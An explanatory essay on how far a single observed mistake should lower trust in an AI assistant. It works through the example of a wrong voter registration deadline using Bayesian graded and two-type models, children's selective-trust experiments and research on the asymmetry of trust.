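# How a single observed mistake should change trust in an AI informant

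## What it means to trust an informant who has made a mistake

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them. Children, for instance, have to take other people's word for the shape of the Earth and the existence of germs, as Pasquini and colleagues (2007) point out. Psychologists and philosophers study how people decide whom to believe, and one obvious guide is whether a source has been right before. Many people now ask questions of AI assistants, which will answer on almost any subject and are sometimes wrong.

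A user in the United States asks an assistant for the last day to register to vote. The assistant gives a date, but the user happens to look at the state election office's page and finds that the deadline is a week earlier. The user then asks the assistant another question, perhaps about which identity documents the polling place accepts, or about something unrelated to voting. How far should the user believe the next answer?

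People often ask AI assistants about voting, and some of the answers are wrong. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November 2026, more than 5% of US conversations with its assistant Claude on its website were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, which it and Gardner (2026) describe in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The testers took popular searches from Google's autocomplete and entered them verbatim. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter in a way that mattered, for example by causing a missed deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong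 or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

By then AI models had proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Evidently that ability does not guarantee that a model will give the correct voter registration deadline. Deadlines differ between states and can change between elections, so a model has to find the current one.

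### Trust, reliability and reliance

An *informant* is a person or system whose statements someone uses as a source of information. With an AI assistant, the informant is the whole product, including the model, its search tool and the company's instructions to it. Parts of the product other than the model can affect the answers a user gets. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put voters' questions to six models in June 2026, five of them through developer interfaces. They warn that these interfaces may lack the election safeguards found in the companies' consumer apps, so a voter using the apps might have seen different answers. The informant can also change between one question and the next. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it would connect Claude to a voting database run by the nonprofit Democracy Works, as reported in The News International's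 *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). A user who caught Claude in an error in September may have had a somewhat different informant by Election Day.

*Reliability* is the probability that an informant's answer to a given kind of question is correct. The words "a given kind of question" are doing real work here. The six models in the June test gave accurate and complete answers to 71% of ordinary voting questions in English, but to only 55% of the same questions in Spanish. When the researchers instead asked leading questions built on false claims about elections, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. So a model can be poor at telling voters what to bring to the polls and good at resisting a rumour about voting machines, and a single figure for its reliability would hide this. (The 71% is probably lower than a national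 figure would be, since de la Fuente and colleagues picked ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were under dispute.)

Whether an answer is correct also depends on whether omissions count as errors. More than half of the faulty English answers in that test got the main point right but left out something a voter would need, such as a required step. The models failed 29% of the time if those omissions count as errors, and 12% of the time if only outdated and inaccurate answers do. Which figure to use depends on what the user wants the answer for.

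*Trust* here means a person's belief about how reliable an informant is, whether stated as a rating or as a probability. In everyday speech the word also covers affection and faith in someone's good will, but the narrower sense has the advantage that we can compare it with the facts. Going by the sample above, someone who gave both ChatGPT's and Claude's voting answers a 90% chance of being right in October 2026 trusted ChatGPT about the right amount and Claude too much.

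*Reliance* is acting on an informant's answer. It depends not only on trust but also on what is at stake and how much effort checking would take, so trust can fall while reliance properly stays the same. *Calibrated reliance* means relying on answers only when they are likely enough to be right for the purpose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user put an assistant's reliability on voting questions at 95% before it made a mistake and puts it at 85% afterward. The user's next question is when the polling place closes. A wrong answer could make the user miss the vote, which the user would mind as much as losing five hours. Looking up the hours on the county's page takes three minutes, so checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above three minutes in 300, or 1%. The user put that chance at 5% before the mistake and puts it at 15% now. Both are above 1%, so the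 user should have been checking before the mistake and should still check now. The loss of trust may be entirely justified, but it doesn't change what the user should do.

The mistake also leaves the user's decision unchanged when little is at stake. If the user asks which bus stops near the polling place, and a wrong answer would waste ten minutes, a three-minute check is worth making only when the chance of error is above 30%. The user can therefore take the answer unchecked both before and after the mistake. The fall in trust from 95% to 85% changes the decision only when the stakes are between these extremes. If a wrong answer would waste half an hour, for example, the threshold is 10%, so the user needs to check only after the mistake.

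A person may keep using an assistant after catching it in an error, yet trust it less. An experimenter could miss this by recording only trust ratings or only whether people keep using the assistant.

### The selective trust task

Most of what psychologists know about children's trust after errors comes from the *selective trust task*, an experiment in which a participant sees informants be right or wrong about known things and then chooses whether to believe them about new things. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, ran one of the first versions with 3- and 4-year-olds. Two informants name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly, and the experimenter checks whether the child noticed which was which. The informants then name objects the child has never seen before. In the form that became standard, the two informants disagree about the new object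 and the child has to side with one of them. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) traces this form to *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005). The child has no independent way to tell who is right about the new object, so if children favour the informant who was accurate before, it must be because of something they took from the earlier round.

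And they do favour that informant, with a qualification. In the 2004 experiment, the children who could say which informant was reliable or unreliable, and did so across two tasks, went on to prefer the new names from the accurate one. Noticing errors was not enough unless the child also attached them to the person who made them. In separate experiments, Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004) found that most 4-year-olds expected an accurate informant to go on being accurate and trusted that informant, while 3-year-olds were less selective. The 4-year-olds' trust had a limit, however. When the reliable informant contradicted something they had seen with their own eyes, they went with their eyes. (The user who believes the election office's page over the assistant is doing something similar, at one remove.)

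The child's choice may not express a belief about reliability, according to a reading that Schütte and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Heyes. Children may simply come to pay more attention to an informant whose words match what they see, such as one who calls a ball a ball, than to one who calls it a dog. They would then learn more from the first informant later on, without having formed an opinion of either.

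Schütte and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of events. Forty-two 5-year-olds first watched two unfamiliar women each point to a different strange object and call it the "Mido". The children then saw one woman name familiar things correctly while the other called a baby a car and an apple a house. Finally, the experimenter asked which object was the Mido. The children knew nothing about either woman when they heard the two claims, so they had no reason to attend to one more than the other. Of the 37 children who settled on a single object, 29 chose the one the accurate woman had named, and 16 of those 29 explained their choice by referring to the speakers' reliability. This result is hard to explain by attention alone, at least in 5-year-olds, but attention may still explain some of what 3-year-olds do.

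The reversed order is also closer to what happens to the user. By the time the user discovers the wrong deadline, they may already have accepted several other answers from the same assistant. A mistake gives some reason to recheck those answers as well as to be careful with the next one.

### One informant or two

Children seem much less discerning when they have only one informant. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies with one informant and with two. When two informants conflict, even 18-month-olds prefer the accurate one. But 2-year-olds with only one informant keep following the informant's hints after that person has proved unreliable, even against their own experience. In another study with a single informant, 3-year-olds still followed cues to a hidden object after eight rounds of false information.

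These results mostly answer different questions, so they are less inconsistent than they look. Suppose a child thinks that one speaker is right nine times in ten and another six times in ten. The child should side with the more accurate speaker whenever the two disagree. But if only the less accurate speaker is present, and the child has nothing else to go on, it is still sensible to believe her. A choice between two informants therefore shows which one the child ranks higher, but not that the child disbelieves the other.

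In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal and colleagues (2010) had an experimenter tell some 3-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. Other 3-year-olds instead saw the experimenter put an arrow on the empty place. All of the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to look in the opposite place, but those who heard the false statement kept being misled. The arrow group's success shows that the task was not too hard for 3-year-olds, so the other group's failure suggests that young children trust spoken statements in particular more than the evidence supports.

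By the age of 5 or 6, children do seem to count a lone informant's errors against her. Mou and colleagues had a stranger walk into a kindergarten room, tell a child the names of the child's parents, and invite the child out to a car to collect a gift. She got the names right for some children and wrong for others. Among 5- and 6-year-olds, 46.7% left with her when the names were right, and only one child left when they were wrong. Among 3- and 4-year-olds, the figures were 68.8% and 57.1%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of about fifteen. The experiment measured reliance, which was badly calibrated even among the older children. Nearly half of those who heard the right names left with her, though knowing the names is very weak evidence that it is safe to go to a stranger's car.

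A user with one assistant open is in the same position as the child with one informant. The level of trust matters then, because the user has to decide whether the assistant is right often enough for the question at hand. Once the user opens a second assistant or the election office's page, it is often enough to rank the sources by reliability. In October 2026, for example, someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude for a voting question needed to know only which was wrong less often. With only Claude available, the same person needed to know whether being right two times in three was good enough, and for a registration deadline it plainly was not.

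### What the user has to work out

In the standard task, the inaccurate informant gets every familiar object wrong, whereas the user's assistant has given one wrong date, possibly after dozens of good answers. How far that one error should lower the user's trust depends on how much evidence the user already had about the assistant, and on whether the error looks more like an occasional slip or a sign of an unreliable source.

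How much a mistake lowers trust is a separate question from which other answers it casts doubt on. The wrong deadline clearly bears on the assistant's answer about identity documents, since both require knowledge of current local rules. It is much less clear that the error bears on the assistant's help with a spreadsheet.

If a county clerk gave out the wrong deadline, most people would conclude that the clerk was careless or poorly trained, and they would hesitate over the clerk's other answers, including the easy ones. They would infer this from a lifetime's experience of which mistakes go together in people. An AI assistant whose underlying model can prove theorems may get a date wrong for reasons that wouldn't apply to the clerk, and different mistakes may accompany that error.

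A run of correct answers might justify restoring lost trust, and so might a repair by the company, such as connecting the AI to an official database, though the user may be unable to tell whether the repair worked. Even a user with the right level of trust would still have to decide what to do with the next answer, and that decision depends as much on the stakes and the three minutes it takes to check the county's page as on the level of trust.

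## The view that one mistake should lower trust only slightly

On one view, the wrong registration deadline is one entry in the assistant's record. If the user had checked forty earlier answers and found them all correct, the record is now forty right answers and one wrong one, and the user should trust the assistant about as much as that record warrants. Someone who now gives the assistant even odds of being right on the next question has let the latest answer outweigh all the earlier ones. Anyone who treated every source this way would soon have none left to trust, because doctors, encyclopedias and election offices all make mistakes.

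### Bayes' rule and the graded model

How far trust should fall is then a matter of arithmetic. *Bayes' rule* is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The result, P(H | E), is the *posterior*, the probability the person should give the hypothesis afterward. To compare two hypotheses, one multiplies the odds between them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

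Suppose the user thinks the assistant is right about voting either 95% or 80% of the time, and finds the two figures equally plausible. A wrong answer has a 5% chance in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. The likelihood ratio is 4, so after one error the user should think the lower figure four times as probable as the higher one. But the user's trust, averaged over the two possibilities, falls only from 87.5% to 83%. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) explain in *Knowledge through social networks* that when someone knows the likelihoods, following Bayes' rule minimises the expected inaccuracy of their beliefs, measured by squared error.

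In the *graded model*, the user spreads belief over every possible reliability r between 0 and 1, rather than over only two figures. This spread is usually described with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1−r)^(b−1). Its mean, a/(a+b), is the user's trust, which is the probability that the next answer will be correct. The user can think of a and b as counts of imagined past successes and failures, as Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) describe in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The larger their total, the less each new answer changes the belief.

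An informant with reliability r gives a wrong answer with probability 1−r. If the user's prior over r is Beta(a, b), seeing one error changes it to Beta(a, b+1), because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by 1−r. Trust, the mean of the distribution, falls from a/(a+b) to a/(a+b+1). A correct answer adds one to a.

| Belief beforehand | Trust beforehand | Trust after one error | Trust after one correct answer |
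|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Beta(95, 5) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A Beta(1, 1) prior fits someone who has no idea how accurate the assistant is, and a single error lowers that person's estimate of its accuracy from 50% to about 33%. For someone with a hundred answers' worth of experience, the same error lowers the estimate by about one percentage point.

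The fall always equals the current trust divided by a+b+1, so its size depends far more on the amount of past evidence, a+b, than on the level of trust. Two users may put the assistant at 90%, one with a belief of Beta(9, 1) and the other with Beta(90, 10). After the same error, the first user's trust should fall to 82% and the second's to 89%. The user in the earlier example, whose trust fell from 95% to 85%, reacted as if they had only eight or nine answers' worth of evidence.

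Errors still count for more than successes in this model. At 90% trust, one error lowers the estimate nine times as much as one correct answer raises it, simply because the user expected a correct answer. (Real users seem to move less than the model prescribes: in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, about half as far.)

### The chance of a first error

If an assistant is right 97% of the time and each answer is independent of the others, the probability that it makes at least one mistake in 20 answers is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. That probability passes 50% at 23 answers and reaches 95% at 100. Even a reliable assistant will therefore probably make a mistake over a long period of use, so seeing one is only weak evidence that the assistant is unreliable.

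How much an error lowers trust should depend on the whole record. If a user checks 20 answers, the chance of finding exactly one wrong is 34% for an assistant that is right 97% of the time, 27% for one that is right 90% of the time, and 6% for one that is right 80% of the time. That record is therefore slightly better evidence for the 97% assistant than for the 90% one, and strong evidence against the 80% one. A user who considered only the error would rank the three in the opposite order.

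Second-hand news of a mistake is even weaker evidence. If an assistant answers millions of questions, somebody will find a blunder and post a screenshot of it, however good the assistant is, so the existence of such a screenshot is almost no evidence about reliability. A test that also counts correct answers is more informative.

The argument for a small loss of trust applies only to users who already have good evidence about the AI's reliability, so it doesn't help someone whose first checked answer turns out to be wrong. How widely it applies depends on how many users have that evidence.

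### Where the prior comes from

The most direct evidence of an assistant's reliability is the user's own experience, but only the answers the user has checked count. Someone who has asked three hundred questions and verified six answers has a record of six, and those six are unlikely to be typical. People tend to check answers that look odd, which can make the assistant seem less reliable than it is. They may also never discover wrong answers that look plausible, which can make it seem more reliable. The user can't tell from the record which effect is larger.

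Published tests can provide evidence of reliability that personal experience lacks. The manufacturer of a pregnancy test, for example, tries it on many women, pregnant and not, and compares the results with what happens later. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that users of medical tests rely on this earlier testing and do not expect to learn the error rate for themselves. A voter could use tests of AI assistants in the same way. If testers had asked an assistant a hundred questions much like the voter's own and found ninety of the answers correct, the voter could reasonably start near Beta(90, 10), and one error would then lower trust from about 90% to 89%.

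The hard part is deciding whether the questions were much like the voter's own. The models in the June 2026 test did much worse in Spanish than in English, so the English score would mislead a Spanish speaker, and the product may have changed since the test. Scores on hard reasoning problems are a still poorer guide to questions about local rules, since language models often perform inconsistently, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

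In the graded model, a user who thinks the test was only loosely relevant can keep its average but shrink the counts, starting from Beta(9, 1) instead of Beta(90, 10). The user then begins with the same trust but loses more of it after a mistake. If there is reason to think that the average doesn't carry over, as with the Spanish speaker, the user should lower the average too.

Most people probably rely on reputation, which is the hardest source to weigh. Ten colleagues who praise an assistant may have tested it on ten different jobs, or they may all have read the same article, in which case their praise counts as only one piece of evidence. They may also never have checked its answers.

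### Judging an answer without checking it

The user with the wrong deadline could check it against the election office's page. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this outcome-based updating, because the listener compares the source's claim with what turned out to be true. Often listeners can't or don't make this comparison, and they then tend to judge the source by whether they expected its claim. If a stranger insists that the Earth is flat, a listener may think a flat Earth very slightly more likely than before, but will also trust the stranger less.

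Philosophers have built this idea into formal models. In the version that Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed, which underlies a simulation program called Laputa, the listener has a spread of belief over reliability, as in the graded model. Let P(h) be the probability that the listener gave a claim before hearing it from the source. For each possible reliability x, the listener multiplies the old density by

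x × P(h) + (1−x) × (1−P(h))

and rescales the result so that it sums to one. If the listener is certain that the claim is false, P(h) is 0 and the multiplier becomes 1−x, which is exactly the graded model's response to an error. If the listener has no opinion, P(h) is one half, the multiplier is the same for every x, and trust doesn't move. Three hundred unchecked answers on matters where the user had no opinion at all should therefore leave trust where it started.

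Von Sydow and colleagues raise the worry that no outcome is ever completely certain, and an election office's page could indeed be out of date. In practice, this uncertainty makes little difference. Suppose the user starts at Beta(9, 1) and, going by the page alone, gives the assistant's date a 2% chance of being right. Trust then falls to 83%, compared with 82% if the user were certain the date was wrong.

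Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a starker model. Their source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss, and the listener is unsure which. It belongs to the family of two-type models, in which an informant is simply good or bad. Writing R for the probability that the source is reliable, a claim with prior probability P(h) changes it to

R × P(h) / (R × P(h) + (1−R) × 0.5)

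Suppose an assistant tells a user that the state accepts student cards as identification at the polls, which the user thought only 10% likely. The user trusts the assistant at 90%, which in Bovens and Hartmann's model means an 80% chance that it is reliable and a 20% chance that it answers by tossing a coin. In both models, the user should now think it 50% likely that the state accepts student cards. But trust falls to 86% in Olsson's model, starting from Beta(9, 1), and to 72% in Bovens and Hartmann's. The difference is due entirely to how each model defines an unreliable source. If the user had known for certain that the claim was false, the chance that the assistant is reliable would have dropped to zero in Bovens and Hartmann's model. A reliable source in that model never errs, so the model is a poor fit for an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

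People judge sources in roughly this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of several described individuals, then told them what each had claimed and asked again. For a severe cough, for example, one man recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings fell by 1.1 points on average after unexpected claims and rose by about half a point after expected ones. In a second sample of 79, ratings rose again after expected claims, but the fall after unexpected ones was only 0.2 points and could have been chance. A further experiment with 416 people did not mention reliability, but participants still found an unrelated second claim about 0.6 points more convincing when the speaker's first claim had been expected than when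 it had been unexpected.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested the strategy by simulating agents who each received ten reports on a single true-or-false question from a source of unknown reliability. All the agents started with trust of about two-thirds, which some adjusted by Olsson's formula and others kept fixed. The agents who adjusted their trust ended up with beliefs no more accurate, on the whole, than those who didn't, and slightly less accurate when the source was good. If the source usually stated the opposite of the truth, neither group detected this.

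A short calculation shows why. An agent starts with no opinion on the question and two-thirds trust in the source. The first report raises the agent's belief in the claim to 67% and leaves trust alone. When the source repeats the claim, it matches what the agent now half believes, so trust rises to 70% and belief to 80%. The source has gained credit merely for being consistent, and a consistently wrong source would gain just as much. (A user who asks an assistant the same question twice, gets the same answer and feels reassured is making this mistake.)

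When Merdes and colleagues told the agents how often claims of this sort were true, those that adjusted their trust coped better with misleading sources. But when nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, these agents relied so heavily on that knowledge that they almost ignored the reports, and with very reliable sources they did worse than agents with fixed trust. The researchers conclude that neither model solves the problem of learning a source's reliability without some record of outcomes.

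An experiment with an actual AI suggests the same. Jones and colleagues had 128 students discuss two-option questions, mostly about physics, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Nobody told the students which answers were correct. The model persuaded them on a fifth question 90% of the time after four conversations in which it had always argued for the right answer, and 89% of the time after four in which it had always argued for the wrong one. When another group learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%.

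The students without feedback had very little evidence of how reliable their model was. By design, each was right on two of the first four questions and wrong on the other two, so the always-right model and the always-wrong one agreed with them equally often. If a user is right about yes-or-no questions with probability q and the assistant is right with probability r, independently of the user, they agree with probability (1−q) + r × (2q−1). When q is one half, they agree half the time, whatever r is. Agreement is a useful sign of reliability only on subjects where the user is usually right, and Jones and colleagues observe that people mostly consult these systems about things they don't know.

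### When the listener is the one who is wrong

The calculation about student cards did not depend on whether the state accepts them. Suppose it does, because the legislature changed the rule in the spring. The assistant was right, but the user was relying on memory of the last election and now trusts the assistant less. If the user also records the answer as an error without looking it up, the record will contain two mistakes when the assistant made only one, and the graded model will treat both entries the same way.

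A loss of trust can lead to further losses. A user who trusts the assistant less is less likely to be persuaded by its next correction, and if the false belief survives, the user will count that correction against the assistant too. In Olsson's model, trust can fall below one half, and the agent then treats each statement from the source as evidence for its opposite. Hahn and colleagues (2024) simulated communities of 30 to 90 such agents. When agents adjusted their trust by whether claims matched their expectations, some communities ended up with members who were almost certain of a claim and others who were almost certain it was false, even if the agents never talked to one another. This never happened among isolated agents with fixed trust. The agents had no loyalties or feelings to protect, yet the splits became more common when they communicated.

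This also gives sources a reason to tell people what they already think. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models news firms whose customers can't observe quality, so they judge it by whether reports match their expectations. The firms slant their reports toward what customers believe to look reliable, which can leave everyone worse off, including the firms. The slant should be smaller when customers get independent evidence of the truth. A company that sells an AI assistant to people who seldom check its answers has much the same incentive.

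So the advice to add each mistake to the record holds only for mistakes the user has confirmed. If an answer merely surprised the user, that is mainly a reason to look it up.

### Errors of different kinds

Even when every entry is confirmed, the graded model classes answers only as right or wrong. Suppose the assistant gave last year's deadline, which the state has since moved by a week, or suppose it told the user to register in person at a police station under a law that doesn't exist. A user who starts at Beta(9, 1) ends at 82% in both cases. Most people would find the invented law more alarming, and they may well be right. A generally careful assistant could easily miss a recent date change, but we would expect a bad assistant to invent a law far more often than a good one would. The two mistakes therefore have different likelihood ratios, which the model doesn't represent.

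Defenders of this view can reply that reliability depends on the kind of question, so the user could keep a separate record for each kind and not let a slip on an obscure rule count against answers to easy questions. That is sensible, but it leaves little evidence for each kind. If a hundred checked answers with ten errors are divided evenly among ten subjects, the belief about each is Beta(9, 1), and another error lowers trust in that subject by eight points, compared with one point if the record is undivided. The small drop for the experienced user depended on treating all the answers as evidence about the same thing.

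Another reply is to count some errors more heavily than others. Models of people's trust in robots already do something similar. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a beta distribution to track a person's trust after each task. *ToP-ToM* (2023) gives the distribution's two parameters separate step sizes, so that a failure can change trust by more or less than a success does, and notes that trust also depends on how difficult or risky the task is. If the user counts the invented law as three ordinary errors, trust falls from 90% to 69%. But the graded model doesn't explain why the number should be three. To justify it, the user would need some idea of how much more often a bad assistant invents laws than a good one does, and the two-type model starts from that comparison.

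An error may also be strange enough to make the user doubt their assumptions about where the answers come from. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money, which makes the recipient worry about the sender if it comes from a family member, but suspect that a scammer sent it if it comes from an acquaintance. A bizarre answer from an assistant that has been right forty times might likewise mean that its search tool has failed, or that the company has switched the user to a weaker model. In the graded model, reliability is the same for every answer. If something like this has happened, the forty earlier answers are poor evidence about the next one.

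## The view that one mistake can expose an unreliable source

The best argument for a large loss of trust after a single mistake is that the mistake is evidence that the source's other answers are doubtful too. If a county clerk gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the clerk may have made a rare slip, or may have started that morning with no training and be answering from memory of another state's rules. The voter can't tell which, but untrained clerks give wrong answers far more often than trained ones. The error therefore makes it more likely that this clerk is untrained, and an untrained clerk's other answers are less reliable.

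### The two-type model

In the *two-type model*, an informant is either good or bad and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good clerks answer wrongly 2% of the time and bad clerks 40% of the time, and that nine clerks in ten are good. Before hearing anything, the voter should expect a correct answer with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.94. Then the clerk gets one wrong. By Bayes' rule,

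P(good | error) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.31

The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds go from nine to one that the clerk is good to twenty to nine that the clerk is bad. The chance that the next answer is correct falls to 0.31 × 0.98 + 0.69 × 0.60, or 0.72. Based on these probabilities alone, and not on panic or resentment, the voter should now expect more than one wrong answer in four, up from one in seventeen.

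The graded model can produce almost the same fall. A voter who starts from Beta(3, 0.2) has 94% trust before an error and 71% after it. The two models differ more once the informant has built up a record. Suppose the clerk gives ten correct answers and then a wrong one. The wrong answer lowers trust from 98% to 92% in the graded model, but only from 98.0% to 97.4% in the two-type model. A bad clerk had only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right, so by then the voter in the two-type model is almost certain that the clerk is good and can put the error down to the occasional mistakes that good clerks make.

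Under the two-type model, a mistake should greatly reduce trust when the listener doesn't yet know what sort of source this is, but hardly reduce it once the listener knows. The model is therefore not always the harsher of the two. The user whose assistant had given forty correct answers before the wrong deadline could accept the two-type model and still lose little trust in the assistant.

There is an important exception. A record protects an informant only if a bad informant would have had a worse one. Take a bookkeeper who has made thousands of correct entries and then records an invoice from a company that doesn't exist. An embezzler's books would also be correct almost everywhere. Say that an honest bookkeeper enters a fictitious invoice once in a million entries, through some freak accident, and an embezzler once in a thousand. An employer who was 99% sure of the bookkeeper's honesty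 checks a thousand entries, finds nothing wrong, and becomes 99.6% sure. One fictitious invoice then brings that figure down to 21%. The next entry is still almost certain to be correct, but the employer would be foolish to take comfort in that, since the false entries will be the ones that cost money. (A run of right answers to questions that any source would get right is no better protection.)

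The size of the loss also depends on how much the two types' error rates differ. If good clerks err 5% of the time and bad ones 20%, still assuming that nine in ten are good, one error lowers trust only from 93.5% to about 90%. The two-type model suits sources that come in distinct sorts, such as thermometers that are either intact or cracked. Weather forecasters probably range from poor to excellent with no gap in the middle, so the graded model describes them better. Anyone who uses the two-type model to justify dropping a source after one error therefore needs some reason to think that bad sources are common enough, and err often enough, to make a bad source a likelier explanation than bad luck.

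### What children do after a few errors

Three-year-olds sometimes behave as if one error were enough to show that a source is unreliable. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) ran the selective trust task with 3- and 4-year-olds. The children watched films of two women naming four familiar objects. One woman was more accurate than the other, by an amount that varied between films. The first experiment had 41 children and the second had 57, before the researchers excluded a few who had agreed with a plainly wrong name. The table shows how often the children then sided with the more accurate woman about objects they didn't know, where guessing would give 50%.

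| Accuracy of the two women | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

The 4-year-olds beat chance with every pair of women, but the 3-year-olds did so only when one of the two had made no errors. Pasquini and colleagues infer that 3-year-olds trust everyone at first and stop trusting anyone who makes a mistake. By that rule, a woman who got one object wrong is no more trustworthy than a woman who got all four wrong, and some of the children complained that both had been "not very good".

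The rule is much cruder than the two-type model. With the clerk's figures, an informant who gives three right answers and one wrong one has a 66% chance of being good, while one who gives four wrong answers has almost no chance. A child who followed the model could easily have chosen between the two women.

It is also doubtful that 3-year-olds really follow the rule. In the second experiment, the researchers asked about each woman separately. The 3-year-olds called the woman who had made one error good about 70% of the time, and the woman who had made three errors good about 28% of the time. Children who distrusted anyone who made an error should have called neither of them good. Perhaps they noticed the difference but couldn't yet use it when they had to pick a name. Pasquini and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would have paired a woman who was always right with one who erred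 once.

The 4-year-olds evidently kept some kind of tally, but they may have counted only errors or compared errors with correct answers. The experiments can't show which, because every woman named four objects. Pasquini and colleagues suggest comparing an informant who makes four errors in eight answers with one who makes four errors in four. A child who counts only errors will rate them equally. An adult who did the same would end up distrusting the people they consult most, such as a longtime doctor, because those people have had more chances to be wrong.

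*Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* (Corriveau, Meints and Harris, 2009) tested whether children give informants any credit for being right. The study involved 131 children aged 3 and 4 in and around Lincoln, England. Besides an accurate and an inaccurate informant, it included a noncommittal one, who never named the familiar objects and only made remarks such as "Let me look at that". The children saw informants in pairs, then answered eleven questions about whom to ask, whom to believe and who was better at naming things. A child who guessed would choose the better informant 5.5 times on average. The 3-year-olds averaged 7.6 when the accurate informant appeared with the inaccurate one, and 7.1 when the inaccurate informant appeared with the noncommittal one. But when the accurate informant appeared with the noncommittal one, they averaged only 6.0, which could have been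 chance. The 4-year-olds beat chance with all three pairs, averaging 9.0 for accurate and inaccurate, 7.1 for inaccurate and noncommittal, and 8.0 for accurate and noncommittal.

Three-year-olds, then, seem to expect accuracy and react only to errors. This is a sensible approach when errors are more informative than correct answers. If nine clerks in ten are good, four correct answers raise the voter's trust only from 94% to 97%, while four errors cut it to 60%. A listener with limited attention would do well to focus on the errors. However, the inaccurate informant in this experiment was wrong all four times, so the result supports a special sensitivity to error but does not show how much a single error changes trust.

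Stanka Fitneva and Kristen Dunfield asked 4-year-olds, 7-year-olds and adults a question, and two people on a screen answered it, one correctly and one incorrectly. The participants could then ask only one of them a second question. According to Medical Xpress' *A single interaction affects the way a child seeks information, study finds* (2010), the adults and 7-year-olds always chose the person who had been right, while the 4-year-olds' choices depended on how the experimenters worded the question.

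So one answer was enough to decide whom people would ask. But this choice shows only which of the two they preferred, so the experiment can't distinguish a small loss of trust from a large one.

Familiarity can also outweigh an error. Corriveau and colleagues mention earlier work by two of them in which 5-year-olds switched to an unfamiliar teacher after their familiar one had been wrong, while 3-year-olds stayed with the teacher they knew. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* (Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues, 2020) cites recent research suggesting that both children and adults may often choose between sources by simple rules unrelated to past accuracy.

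### Why adults lose trust faster than they gain it

Adults, too, react more to an adviser's failures than to successes. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed a view of an adviser quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

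The psychologist Paul Slovic made this unevenness well known among people who study attitudes to risk. His central claim in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), which other researchers call the *asymmetry principle*, is that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In the survey archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), respondents read 45 invented news items about a fictitious nuclear power plant and rated how far each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much greater effect than good news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

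By Bayes' rule, anyone who expects good news must change their opinion more on bad news than on good. The asymmetry is therefore not a bias, but it also doesn't prove that a single failure should count heavily. The voter at the county office starts 90% sure that the clerk is good. A correct answer raises that by less than 4 percentage points and an error lowers it by 59, but the voter expects about sixteen correct answers for every error, so the rises and falls cancel out on average. If they didn't, the voter could predict which way their opinion would move on average, and should already have changed it. The graded model has the same property.

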